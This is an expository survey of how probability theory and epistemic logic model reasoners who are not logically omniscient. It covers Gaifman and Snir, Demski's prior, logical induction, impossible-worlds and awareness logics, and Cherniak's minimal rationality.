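Gaifman and Snir assume an agent who knows all of arithmetic and study what she can learn about everything else. They add "empirical" symbols to the language, such as H(n) for "the nth toss lands heads". Their possible worlds all contain the same ordinary numbers and differ only in empirical facts, such as how the coin lands. The language can express complex hypotheses about these facts, such as that the coin lands heads on exactly the prime-numbered tosses.

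Suppose the agent observes the tosses one after another. Gaifman and Snir prove that, with probability 1, her credence in each sentence of the language tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. They also prove that if two people give probability 0 to the same sentences, and formulas of arithmetic can define both priors, then with probability 1 their credences converge uniformly over all sentences. However, "probability 1" here is the agent's own probability, and the theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes. Gaifman and Snir call this an "inner justification" and do not claim that it justifies any particular prior.

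An agent who begins with credence 0 in a hypothesis can never learn that it is true, and Gaifman and Snir call such a prior dogmatic about the hypothesis. Ideally a prior would not be dogmatic about anything consistent, but Gaifman and Snir prove that every definable prior is. Their proof numbers the sentences of arithmetic and uses the hypothesis that the coin lands heads on exactly those tosses whose numbers belong to true sentences. This hypothesis is consistent. But if a definable prior gave it positive probability, we could define arithmetical truth, because a sentence would be true if and only if the prior gave positive probability to the hypothesis together with heads on that sentence's toss. Tarski's theorem rules out such a definition, so every definable prior gives the hypothesis probability 0.

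A second argument, which Gaifman and Snir adapt from Hilary Putnam, concerns far less exotic hypotheses. For any computable prior, we can build a computable sequence of tosses that someone with that prior never learns to predict. At each step, we calculate the probability of heads given the outcomes so far and choose the less likely outcome. Because we can only approximate these probabilities, we may sometimes choose an outcome with a probability slightly above one half, but we can keep it below 0.6. The first twenty outcomes then have a joint prior probability of at most 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. However long the pattern has held, someone with this prior is never more than 60% confident that it will hold on the next toss.

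Another computable prior can be certain of that pattern from the start, but it will miss other patterns. Gaifman and Snir show that one can always reduce dogmatism, but never eliminate it, by moving to a prior that is harder to define.

Their definition of "definable" requires a formula for the prior's values only on combinations of simple observations, such as "toss 5 lands heads and toss 9 does not". Those values determine all the others, but no formula gives the values for sentences about arithmetic itself. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of having a language that contains arithmetic.

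### Gaifman's local probabilities

Gaifman later gave up the single assignment of probabilities to all sentences. In a 2004 article in *Synthese* on reasoning with limited resources, he represented people who have not finished their calculations by assigning probabilities only to a small, finite set of sentences that the reasoner can survey. Only deductions that stay inside this set constrain the probabilities.

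Suppose the set contains "the millionth digit of π is a 7" and "the millionth digit of π is odd", along with their combinations. The reasoner can see that 7 is odd, which leaves three possibilities. She might give 0.1 to a 7, 0.4 to some other odd digit and 0.5 to an even digit. These credences are coherent within the set, and Bayes' theorem applies to them. If a reliable friend tells her the digit is odd, her credence in a 7 rises to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

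The digit's calculation is a long series of sentences, none of which is in the set. If she adds them all, the set will contain a proof of the digit's value, and her credence that it is 7 will have to become 0 or 1. She therefore has to be logically omniscient only about what can be proved within the set she is considering. This resembles Garber's hand-held calculator, but Gaifman applies the idea directly to arithmetic, whereas Garber treated his sentences as unanalysed letters.

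Like Hacking's test, though, local coherence allows a credence of either 0.1 or 0.9 that a digit is 7, so good guesses require something more.

### Drawing a theory at random

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Abram Demski returned to assigning probabilities to every sentence of the language. Ray Solomonoff had proposed in the 1960s to predict a sequence of bits by mixing the predictions of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. This method is hard to apply to the truth values of all sentences. A program has to print such a sequence in order, whereas the consequences of a theory emerge in no fixed order, and no program can decide in general whether a given sentence is among them.

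Demski's solution was to build a theory at random. The process starts with the axioms and draws random sentences forever, with each extra symbol halving a sentence's chance of being drawn. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with everything kept so far and discards the rest. A sentence's probability is the chance that the resulting theory contains or implies it.

Every run produces a complete and consistent theory, so the probability assignment is a weighted mixture of such theories and is therefore coherent. Any sentence the axioms leave open gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because either it or its negation might be drawn first. A program can approximate the assignment by searching longer and longer for contradictions. But the lottery fails the Gaifman condition. If a generalisation is true but unprovable, its negation is consistent with the axioms and could be drawn first,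 so the generalisation's probability stays below 1.

Paul Christiano raised a different concern, about how the lottery handles statistical information. Let a, b and c be three undecided sentences, let q be "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and suppose that a and q are much shorter than b and c. The lottery will usually settle a first, then q, then b, then c. If true and false are equally likely whenever both are possible, then a is true in half of the runs where q is true, while b and c are each true in a quarter of them. Someone who knew only that exactly one of the three was true would presumably prefer to give each a probability of one third.

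Several variants followed. *A Modification to the Demski Prior* proposes drawing random programs that print lists of sentences, but *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues, in a proof sketch with an admitted gap, that this version does not match Solomonoff's method on empirical problems. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a related prior for a reasoner who learns theorems one at a time. An undecided sentence or its negation could always be drawn next, so the sentence's probability stays between a fixed floor above 0 and a fixed ceiling below 1, whatever order someone chooses to prove theorems in.

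In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther sought a prior for higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties and functions as well as objects. They wanted the prior to avoid dogmatism and to satisfy the Gaifman condition, so that observations can confirm a generalisation, as in the raven example. They proved that priors meeting all their criteria exist and constructed some explicitly. The remaining question was whether a computer could approximate such a prior.

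### Why the wishes conflict

Not every sentence of arithmetic can be given a sensible probability. Will Sawin and Demski proved this at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the write-up seventeen months later. Their result is stronger than what follows from Tarski's theorem because it assumes only a small part of the Gaifman condition and some weak coherence properties.

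A Π₁ sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, has the form "for every n, F(n)", where a calculation can check F for any given n. A Π₂ sentence, such as the twin prime conjecture, has the form "for every m there is an n such that G(m, n)", where a calculation can check G for any given m and n. Sawin and Demski show that if a program's probabilities converge, and the limit is 1 for every true Π₁ sentence, then the program must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences.

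A short proof uses a sentence about its own probability. Gödel's technique for self-reference lets us construct an arithmetical sentence λ equivalent to "on infinitely many days, the program gives λ a probability below 1%". This is a Π₂ sentence because it means "for every day m there is a later day n on which the program gives λ less than 1%".

Suppose λ is false. Then after some day m, the program always gives λ a probability of at least 1%. The sentence "on every day after m, the program gives λ at least 1%" is a true Π₁ sentence, so the program's probability for it tends to 1. But this sentence entails that λ is false, so by coherence the probability of λ must tend to 0. It then eventually stays below 1%, which makes λ true, a contradiction. So λ is true, which means that its probability is below 1% on infinitely many days and the limit is at most 1%.

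The same argument works with any other threshold in place of 1%. A threshold as small as 1 divided by 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to write, so λ can be short and still get an extremely low probability. This is why Demski's lottery, which guarantees every open sentence a minimum probability depending on its length, could not have assigned probability 1 to all true Π₁ sentences.

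Gaifman and Snir's similar-looking theorem about dogmatic priors concerns an agent who knows all of arithmetic from the start and is uncertain only about the coin. Sawin and Demski's theorem is about reasoners who are still learning arithmetic, and it forces a choice on anyone designing one.

### Sentences about their own probabilities

Any language that contains arithmetic has sentences like λ, so a sensible assignment must handle them. Because of such sentences, an agent cannot always know her own probabilities exactly. Consider a sentence G equivalent to "my probability for G is below 0.5". If her probability for G is below 0.5 and she knows it, she must be certain of G, so her probability is 1, which is a contradiction. If it is 0.5 or more and she knows it, she must be certain that G is false, so her probability is 0, which is also a contradiction.

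In a 2013 draft, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász weakened the requirement slightly. Their version requires that if the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, she is certain that it does. Any probability for G above or below 0.5 is still contradictory, but exactly 0.5 is now possible. She is then certain that her probability for G lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer bounds on either side of 0.5, but she remains unsure whether it is below 0.5.

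They proved that a coherent assignment can satisfy this condition for all sentences at once, including those about its own probabilities. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable assignment exists without constructing it. Their language contains a special symbol for the agent's probabilities. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* removes this symbol and again uses a fixed-point argument, this time to look for an assignment definable by a formula of the original language.

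Catrin Campbell-Moore (2015) instead allowed some sentences about their own probabilities to have a range of values rather than an exact one. She adapted Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which builds up the true sentences in stages and leaves paradoxical ones without a truth value. She argued that the principle of knowing one's own probabilities becomes consistent if it is stated with a truth predicate. Both solutions describe what an ideal assignment could be like, but not how a limited reasoner might work towards one.

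### The algorithms of 2016

Demski's lottery converges to coherent probabilities, but this doesn't constrain the probabilities an approximating program assigns along the way. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two claims about a program run on input 7, one that it outputs 0 and the other that it outputs 1. A reasoner could be certain of both claims until she runs the program, and then correct herself. If she does this every time, her probabilities are coherent in the limit, but she never learns to see in advance that such claims exclude each other.

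Two lines of work published shortly before *Logical Induction* each dealt with part of this problem. Scott Garrabrant and several collaborators devised the Benford test to check whether an algorithm can learn statistical patterns. The test uses a fast-growing sequence that begins with 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and nobody can calculate its first digit. But by Benford's law, which describes the leading digits of many sets of numbers, about 30.1% of the numbers in such a sequence should begin with a 1. An algorithm passes if its probability for "the nth number begins with a 1" tends to 0.301, assuming that no quick method predicts the digit better.

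"Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" gives an algorithm that passes the Benford test and also assigns the right probabilities to other sentences whose truth values look random to every fast method. However, nothing in the algorithm makes the probabilities of logically related sentences consistent with one another.

*Inductive Coherence* (2016) solved the complementary problem. Its algorithm outputs probabilities that converge to a coherent assignment, and it learns simple logical relationships between sentences before it can prove or disprove them. If a fast program can list groups of sentences, and it is provable that exactly one sentence in each group is true, the algorithm's probabilities for each group must approach a sum of 1. This handles the two claims about the program's output, but it does not require good guesses about frequencies, such as a probability of 1/10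 that a distant digit of π is 7.

Neither approach did what the other did, and for a few months it was unclear how to combine them. *Logical Induction* replaced both later the same year by deriving both kinds of learning from its single requirement about traders.

### What logical induction gives up

Sawin and Demski's theorem implies that a computable reasoner must give up at least one desirable property. Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability, coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism, but gave up the Gaifman condition, even in its weak form for Π₁ sentences. By the measure-over-models theorem, a logical inductor's limiting probabilities are therefore a mixture of complete theories, some of which are false of the ordinary natural numbers.

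A logical inductor's probability for Goldbach's conjecture tends to 1 if the axioms prove the conjecture and to 0 if the conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true but unprovable, the probability converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Checking more cases will never bring it to 1, because the inductor always gives some probability to theories in which the conjecture fails at a nonstandard number. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine the limit, so two logical inductors may permanently disagree about the conjecture's probability.

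This is a real drawback, because most mathematicians who use Peano arithmetic are confident that it is consistent, but a logical inductor that reasons from Peano's axioms can never become certain of Con. Giving it the stronger axioms of standard set theory would help in this case, since they prove Con, but it could then never become certain that set theory is consistent.

The loss matters less for claims with a time limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction, considers programs that run forever, although the axioms may not prove that they do. A search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic is such a program if the axioms are consistent. The inductor's probability that the search will eventually succeed does not tend to 0. However, for any computable function f, such as f(n) = 10 to the power 10ⁿ, the inductor's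 probability on day n that the search will succeed within f(n) steps does tend to 0.

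## How do epistemic logics model agents who miss consequences of what they know?

The proposals so far attach probabilities to sentences. Epistemic logic deals with knowledge, which an agent either has or lacks, and it has similar trouble with unfinished reasoning. Suppose Alice knows the axioms of arithmetic but doesn't know that 9,991 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller numbers. (They are 97 and 103.) Let A be the conjunction of the axioms that the proof uses, and let N be "9,991 is composite". Hintikka's clause for knowledge is:

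Alice knows p if and only if p is true at every world she considers possible.

N is true at every logically possible world where A is true, so this clause implies that Alice knows N. To describe her correctly, logicians have changed either the worlds or the clause.

### Worlds where logic fails

In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1975) kept the rule that a person knows whatever is true in all her alternatives, but argued that these include worlds that look possible to her although logic rules them out. Alice can then know A without knowing its consequence N, if A is true in all her alternatives and N is false in at least one.

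He took his examples from Veikko Rantala's urn models. In an ordinary model, "some number x" and "some number y" range over the same numbers. Rantala compared checking a sentence to drawing balls from an urn, and allowed the contents to change between draws. N means that some x and some y, both greater than 1, have the product 9,991. If drawing 97 removes 103 from the urn, and drawing 103 removes 97, then N is false, even though both numbers were in the urn at the start. Someone who inspected only the first draw would notice nothing wrong.

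In 1982 Rantala gave a simpler and more permissive method, which assigns each sentence a truth value independently at an impossible world, so "A and N" can be true at a world where N is false.

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, wanted a more orderly logic that would also be practical for computer programs that store knowledge. He separated what an agent explicitly believes from what her beliefs imply. In place of worlds he used situations, which may make a sentence true, false, both or neither:

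Alice explicitly believes p if and only if p is true in every situation she considers possible.

Her implicit beliefs are the sentences true at all the ordinary worlds that fit those situations, so they are closed under logical consequence. Her explicit beliefs needn't even include "N or not N", because a situation may leave N undecided.

Let M be the multiplication "97 × 103 = 9,991", and suppose Alice explicitly believes both M and "if M then N", which Levesque treats as "not M, or N". She can still fail to believe N, but only if she considers a situation in which M is both true and false. She must also believe "either N, or M is both true and false", since this is true in every situation where her two beliefs are true. This seems a strange account of an ordinary oversight, because people who fail to combine two facts aren't usually considering a situation in which one of them is both true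 and false.

### Changing the clause

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, extended Levesque's logic to several agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs, and added two logics of their own. The first keeps ordinary worlds but imposes a second condition:

Alice knows p if and only if p is true at every world she considers possible and p belongs to her awareness set.

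The awareness set is a list of sentences that the modeller supplies. N is true at all of Alice's worlds, but she doesn't know it unless it is on the list.

The idea fits someone who has never heard of composite numbers, so their list lacks every sentence that mentions them. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that the standard economic models of unawareness can essentially be understood this way. But Alice understands N and may have spent all afternoon on it. To describe her, we have to let "aware of" mean something like "has worked out", and then the list shows what she doesn't know but not why she doesn't know it.

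Fagin and Halpern's other logic treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs:

Alice believes p if and only if, in at least one of her frames of mind, p is true at every world she considers possible.

This logic suits Hacking's woman on her way to the closed library. In one frame of mind she believes that the library closes at noon on public holidays, in another she believes that today is a public holiday, and she never combines the two. But the beliefs within each frame are still closed under logical consequence. If Alice has all of A in mind at once, she also believes N, so this logic can't describe someone who has all the premises in mind but hasn't worked out what follows from them.

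The journal version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), stresses that logical omniscience has several sources. A single clause is unlikely to deal with all of them.

Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi (1994) made the work itself part of the definition. In the simplest case, with one agent, their clause is:

Alice knows p if and only if her algorithm answers "Yes" when given p.

The algorithm may also answer "No" or "?". Suppose Alice tests a number by dividing it by everything from 2 to 50. Her algorithm returns "?" for N, because the smallest prime factor of 9,991 is 97. If she continues to 100, it returns "Yes". Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm sound if it says "Yes" only to sentences that are true at every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only to sentences that are false at one or more of those worlds. The clause doesn't require soundness, so it can also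 describe someone who makes mistakes.

Algorithmic knowledge works well in the study of security. A logically omniscient eavesdropper could read any coded message whose content follows from what he has intercepted, however long the calculation. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described a more realistic eavesdropper, who can take messages apart, join them together and decode them with keys he holds, but can't crack a code. An algorithm that searches for derivations under these rules determines whether the eavesdropper can extract a given message, which is exactly what a designer of security protocols wants to know. Kurt Konolige used a similar idea for belief in general. In *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, which began as a thesis in 1984, an agent believes what she can derive from an initial set of sentences, and her rules of inference may be too few to derive everything that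 follows.

Sometimes the modeller doesn't know the algorithm an agent uses. If Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decoded a message, she may have no idea how Eve would do it. Halpern and Pucella suggest that Alice model Eve's awareness instead, with some worlds where Eve is aware of the message's content and others where she is not.

### When do the models differ?

Halpern and Pucella compare impossible worlds, awareness, algorithms and simply listing what an agent knows. They begin with an older theorem, due to Heinrich Wansing and others, that in one sense all four can describe exactly the same states of knowledge. For Alice to know exactly the sentences in any given finite set, we can list them, have her algorithm return "Yes" for those sentences only, or have her consider just one impossible world, where only they are true. For awareness, we put the sentences in her awareness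 set and suppose that she considers no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true at all the worlds she considers possible, so the awareness set alone determines what she knows.

Without further restrictions, these models therefore impose no laws on what an agent knows. Alice may know "A and N" without knowing N, and she may know both a sentence and its negation. Because the framework can fit every possible state of knowledge, we learn very little about any of them from it.

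The equivalence no longer holds once Alice has to consider at least one logically possible world. She then can't know both N and its negation in either the awareness model or the impossible-worlds model. But if she knows that she knows N, it follows in the impossible-worlds model that she knows N. This doesn't follow in the awareness model, because her awareness set may vary from world to world and may contain "Alice knows N" without containing N. If we also require that whatever she knows is true, the two models are equivalent again.

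This matters because probabilities must be assigned to at least one world. Halpern and Pucella put weights on the worlds Alice considers possible and derive her credences from those weights, just as weights on models give coherent probabilities. In an awareness model these worlds all obey logic, so her credences are logically omniscient. If she is certain of A, she has credence 1 in its consequence N, even if N is missing from her awareness set and she therefore doesn't know it.

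Impossible worlds do limit her credences. Suppose Alice divides her weight as follows:

| World | Weight |
|---|---|
| N true, "not N" false | 0.4 |
| N false, "not N" true | 0.3 |
| Both true | 0.2 |
| Neither true | 0.1 |

Alice's credences of 0.6 in N and 0.5 in "not N" add up to 1.1. Halpern and Pucella prove that when impossible worlds are unrestricted, credences don't have to satisfy any law of probability except that each lies between 0 and 1. (Mikaël Cozic had made a similar observation in 2005.) So the model allows even the bettor who gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Awareness models have the opposite problem, because they constrain Alice's credences too much.

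Halpern and Pucella prefer impossible worlds for a case much like Alice's, in which someone doesn't know whether a number is prime. She seems to have two possibilities in mind, one of them impossible. But it is hard to say what the impossible world is like. If she understands multiplication and looks closely at a world where 9,991 is prime, she will find that 97 and 103 are factors of 9,991 there.

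One suggestion is that people describe their alternatives only roughly. If Alice cares about three numbers, she can start with eight worlds, one for each way of labelling the numbers "prime" or "composite", and leave out the details of multiplication. She knows that only one of the eight is possible but can't tell which. If she then works out that the first number is prime and the second composite, she discards six worlds and keeps two. A simple test can also remove worlds that are clearly impossible, such as any where 3 is composite, but it won't settle whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is prime. Her set of worlds resembles Hacking's list of personal possibilities, which also gets shorter as a person reasons. Since every world labels each number in exactly one way, Alice's credences that a number is prime and that it is composite add up to 1, but the model doesn't specify how she should divide her credence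 among the eight worlds.

### Too much logic or none

We can therefore describe ignorance easily enough. It is much harder to describe ignorance in someone who can reason.

In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper describe a person in fragile health who is about to leave the house. She sees heavy snow and believes she should wear a winter jacket in heavy snow. We expect her to put the jacket on, but only because we assume she can draw a simple conclusion. If impossible worlds can make any set of sentences true, she may consider a world where it is snowing heavily, the rule about jackets holds and she needs no jacket. The model then can't explain why she puts the jacket on.

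The usual alternative is to let impossible worlds obey a weaker logic, as Levesque's situations do. The agent must then know everything that follows from its knowledge in the weaker logic, however long the derivation. Bjerring and Skipper add that this misdescribes many limited reasoners. For example, a program that searches for proofs in classical logic misses theorems because it runs out of time, not because its logic is weak.

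Weakening the requirement so that agents must know only the easy consequences of what they know still commits them to knowing every consequence, at least if every proof consists of easy steps. Suppose a consequence is easy if the agent can reach it by applying a rule of inference once, and suppose the proof of N from A has 200 lines. Alice knows A, so she knows the first line. The second line is an easy consequence of what she now knows, so she knows that too. By line 200 she knows N. The argument does not depend on worlds, so it also applies to any theory that requires agents to believe every easy consequence of their beliefs.

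Bjerring had reached a related result in a different way in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*. He quoted a letter from David Lewis, who thought he could reason about subtly impossible situations while rejecting blatantly impossible ones, but admitted he didn't understand the distinction. "It rains and it does not rain" is blatantly impossible, while a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem is subtly impossible because few people could refute it by their own reasoning. Bjerring asked whether a model could include the subtly impossible worlds and leave out the blatant ones, which he defined as those that one step of reasoning can refute. He proved that it can't if every world settles every sentence.

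Suppose a world decides every sentence and makes A true and N false, even though N can be proved from A. Since N is false, the proof has a first line that is false at the world, and the negation of that line is true there. The line follows in one step from A or earlier lines, which are all true at the world, so a single step of reasoning refutes the world. The argument does not apply to worlds that leave some sentences undecided, but an agent who considers such a world possible may fail to know something that follows in one step from what she knows.

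### Replies to the dilemma

Mark Jago accepts that a limited agent must miss an easy consequence somewhere, but holds that there is never a definite fact about where. Removing one grain from a heap never clearly turns it into something else, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. In the same way, Alice clearly knows A and clearly doesn't know N, but we can't definitely say that her knowledge stops at any particular line of the 200-line proof. This explains why it sounds wrong to accuse a competent person of missing one particular easy step. I think the account fits real proofs less well, because someone who stopped reading a proof at line 57 has a fairly definite point where their knowledge stops.

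Bjerring and Skipper reject the requirement that competent agents already believe the easy consequences of their beliefs. They count an agent as competent if she can answer correctly as soon as someone asks. The question prompts her to draw the inference, which moves her from one state of belief to another. Alice is competent if she can reach every easy consequence of her beliefs within some small number of steps n, even if she hasn't yet taken those steps. Since each step takes effort, the argument about the 200-line proof now shows only that she could come to know N if she carried on, not that she already knows it.

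Mattias Skipper Rasmussen had defended the premise of this view, arguing that we can't expect a limited agent's knowledge to obey any closure principle except the trivial one that someone who knows p knows p, though we can still expect her to reason. Earlier models had also included inference. In the step logic of Jennifer Drapkin and Donald Perlis, a clock advances as the agent reasons, and she can use each new conclusion at the next tick. Fernando Velázquez-Quesada (2009) let an agent enlarge her awareness set by applying rules of inference. Mai (2024) developed another dynamic logic with impossible worlds and compared it with Bjerring and Skipper's.

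I think modelling reasoning in steps is the right answer to the dilemma, but the number of steps is only a rough measure of difficulty. The four-card puzzle, which *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* uses as an example, illustrates this. Each card has a number on one side and a colour on the other, and the visible sides show 3, 8, red and brown. To test the rule that a card with an even number on one side is red on the other, you must turn over the 8 and the brown card. Each choice takes about one inference, yet in Peter Wason's experiments with similar puzzles, most people overlooked the card that corresponds to the brown one.

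Counting steps also ignores the effort of finding a proof. Anyone who thinks of multiplying 97 by 103 can show that 9,991 is composite in a few lines, but Alice doesn't know which numbers to multiply. For a number with several hundred digits, the proof could still be a single multiplication, but nobody might be able to find it. In a model where Alice knows whatever she could infer in a few steps, she would know that this number is composite too.

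In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) set aside limited resources and ask what knowledge requires of any agent. They distinguish a sentence's truth conditions from its topic, so on their account someone can know that today is Tuesday without knowing a theorem of set theory, which is about something else. It is less clear that topic could explain how Alice can know her axioms without knowing N, since both are about numbers and multiplication.

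### Paying for knowledge

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) is in the awareness-logic tradition. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as finding the right balance between idealisation and the agent's logical abilities, and examines the problem by modelling ignorance directly. If being ignorant about N means knowing neither N nor its negation, then on Hintikka's original clause nobody who knows the axioms can be ignorant about N.

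*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) models agents with limited resources for gathering evidence. It starts from a logic in which a piece of evidence is a set of worlds, and observing it rules out all the others. It then labels each piece with the budgets of time, memory or energy that would be enough to observe it. The resulting logics can therefore distinguish what an agent could observe in principle from what she can observe within her budget. Suppose one measurement takes 3 units and another takes 5, and that doing both takes 8. An agent with a budget of 5 can make either measurement but not both, so she can't learn anything that depends on combining them. The paper gives complete sets of axioms for these logics.

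The budget limits observation, but Alice's difficulty is with deduction. In the standard form of this kind of logic, evidence establishes a sentence if the sentence is true at every world the evidence leaves open. Any evidence that establishes A therefore also establishes N, without using more of the budget. To model Alice, the logic would have to count inferences against the budget as well.

### Comparison with logical induction

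| | Impossible worlds, awareness and algorithms | Step-based logics | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or degrees | Alice knows N or she doesn't, though Halpern and Pucella add weights on worlds | She believes N or she doesn't | A credence from 0 to 1 in every sentence |
| Description or standard | Describes a state, with few or no demands on it | Describes a state and which conclusions are within reach | A standard for the whole sequence of credences |
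| How beliefs change | The modeller supplies new worlds, a new list or more computing time | The agent applies a rule of inference | New theorems arrive, and the algorithm resets its credences each day so that no efficient trader can exploit them |
| Number of agents | One or many | Usually one | One, though it can reason about other programs |
| Self-reference | Operators for "Alice knows that", so no sentence refers to itself | The same | Sentences about the reasoner's own credences |

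The last row shows the difference that Garrabrant and colleagues emphasise in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. In most epistemic logics, "Alice knows that" is an operator attached to a finished sentence, so a sentence can describe Alice's knowledge of other sentences but not her knowledge of that sentence itself. If we instead treat knowledge as a property of sentences in arithmetic, we can construct a sentence κ equivalent to "Alice does not know κ". If Alice knew κ, it would be true, so she wouldn't know it. Therefore she doesn't know κ, and because κ is equivalent to that statement, we have proved κ. But if Alice knows every theorem, she knows κ, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963.

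Some sentences of arithmetic are about a logical inductor's own credences. For each day n, there is a sentence that says "on day n, the inductor gives this sentence a probability below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probability for the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.8. They compare the inductor to a person whose friend has a brain scanner and asks, "How confident are you that your confidence in this very claim will be below 80% at ten tomorrow morning?" The person's confidence ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

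Epistemic logicians often require that someone who knows p also knows that she knows it. Logical inductors approximately satisfy a similar requirement for their credences. If an inductor's credence in the nth sentence of an efficiently generated list is between 0.6 and 0.7 on day n, and not too close to either limit, the inductor is almost certain that day that its credence is in that range, and the remaining doubt vanishes as n grows. Inductors also trust their later credences. Roughly, if an inductor learns that its later credence in a sentence will be above 0.9, its current credence becomes at least about 0.9. This holds only if it learns the later credence with limited precision. If it learned the exact value, it could judge sentences like the one in the scanner example more accurately than it will later.

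Epistemic logic is better than logical induction at describing several people at once. It can express that Alice knows that Eve doesn't know whether 9,991 is composite, and logicians use it to study what a group knows in common. In game theory, *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) uses Rantala's worlds for players who may consider logically impossible courses of play. A logical inductor could have a credence about Eve's knowledge if someone described Eve to it as a program, but Garrabrant and colleagues offer no theory of shared knowledge. Step-based logics can also show which inference produced which belief, and how far Alice is from N today. Garrabrant and colleagues, by contrast, concede that the way their algorithm updates its credences is "not very transparent".

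The logics of knowledge leave out the opinion Alice might reasonably have before she finds a factor. Near 10,000, only about one number in nine is prime, so she could start with a credence of about 0.89 that 9,991 is composite. When she notices that 9,991 is odd, she should lower this to about 0.78, because none of the even numbers in that range are prime. An impossible-worlds model with weights can represent these credences, but it would also allow a credence of 0.1. A logical inductor has to assign reasonable credences to such statements in the long run.

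## How much inference can be demanded of a reasoner with limited time?

Most logics of knowledge demand either too much inference of an agent or none at all. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak defended a position between these extremes in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). In his view, an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would help her get what she wants, given what she believes. If her beliefs contradict each other, she must sometimes remove some of the contradictions.

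Cherniak requires a reasoner to make some inferences because beliefs would otherwise explain nothing. We expect a woman who believes it is raining, and who wants to stay dry, to take an umbrella. If she never made any inferences, we could not use her beliefs to predict her actions, and we would have no reason to say she had any beliefs. Cherniak does not require a reasoner to make all inferences because every real agent has limited time and memory.

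Philosophers had tended to treat such limits as a matter for teachers and engineers. Cherniak (1983) argued that this was a mistake, at least for memory. Almost all philosophers had idealised memory, including W. V. Quine in his well-known picture of a person's beliefs as a single connected system. In one of Cherniak's examples, a man who doesn't want to die holds a burning match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He knows that the match is burning and that a flame can ignite petrol, but he can think about only a small part of what he remembers at any one time, and he hasn't recalled the relevant fact. His mistake is terrible, but someone who searched her whole memory before every action would never do anything.

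Cherniak ranks inferences by how difficult they are for a particular kind of agent, and uses the ranking to say which inferences we can expect. He calls it a feasibility ordering, and psychologists have to determine what it is. Unlike a count of steps, it can explain why people find one card in Wason's puzzle so much harder than the other.

Cherniak thought that other creatures might find our hardest inferences easy and our easiest ones hard, so no particular inference is required of every rational agent. *The Universality of Logic* argues instead that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities, and that no correct ranking of inferences by difficulty can count those as too difficult. Even if Cherniak is right, requiring an agent to make "some" inferences is a very weak demand until psychologists supply the ranking.

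### Checking 138 beliefs

Checking beliefs for consistency with a truth table can take far too long, even though requiring consistency seems more modest than requiring a reasoner to infer every consequence of its beliefs. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row of the table in the time light takes to cross a proton. He concluded that it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent propositions in twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe.

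Light crosses a proton in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer can check about 1.1 × 10⁴¹ rows in that time. A table for 138 propositions has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would have checked roughly a third of them.

A faster computer hardly helps, because each new proposition doubles the number of rows in the truth table. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a 250-digit binary number exceeds the age of the universe in Planck times, which are about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds each. So a computer that had checked one row per Planck time since the universe began would still not have finished a table for 250 propositions.

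Cherniak's figure applies only to truth tables. Better programs skip most of the rows and often settle much larger problems quickly. The argument that checking consistency is hard in general rests on the theory of NP problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time even if finding them is hard. Checking whether a set of truth-functional sentences is consistent is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this.

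Checking credences for coherence is as hard as checking sentences for consistency. Given a finite list of truth-functional sentences with a credence for each, the problem is to decide whether any coherent assignment has those values. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is also NP-complete. It is at least as hard as checking consistency because, when all the credences are 1, they are coherent exactly when the sentences are consistent.

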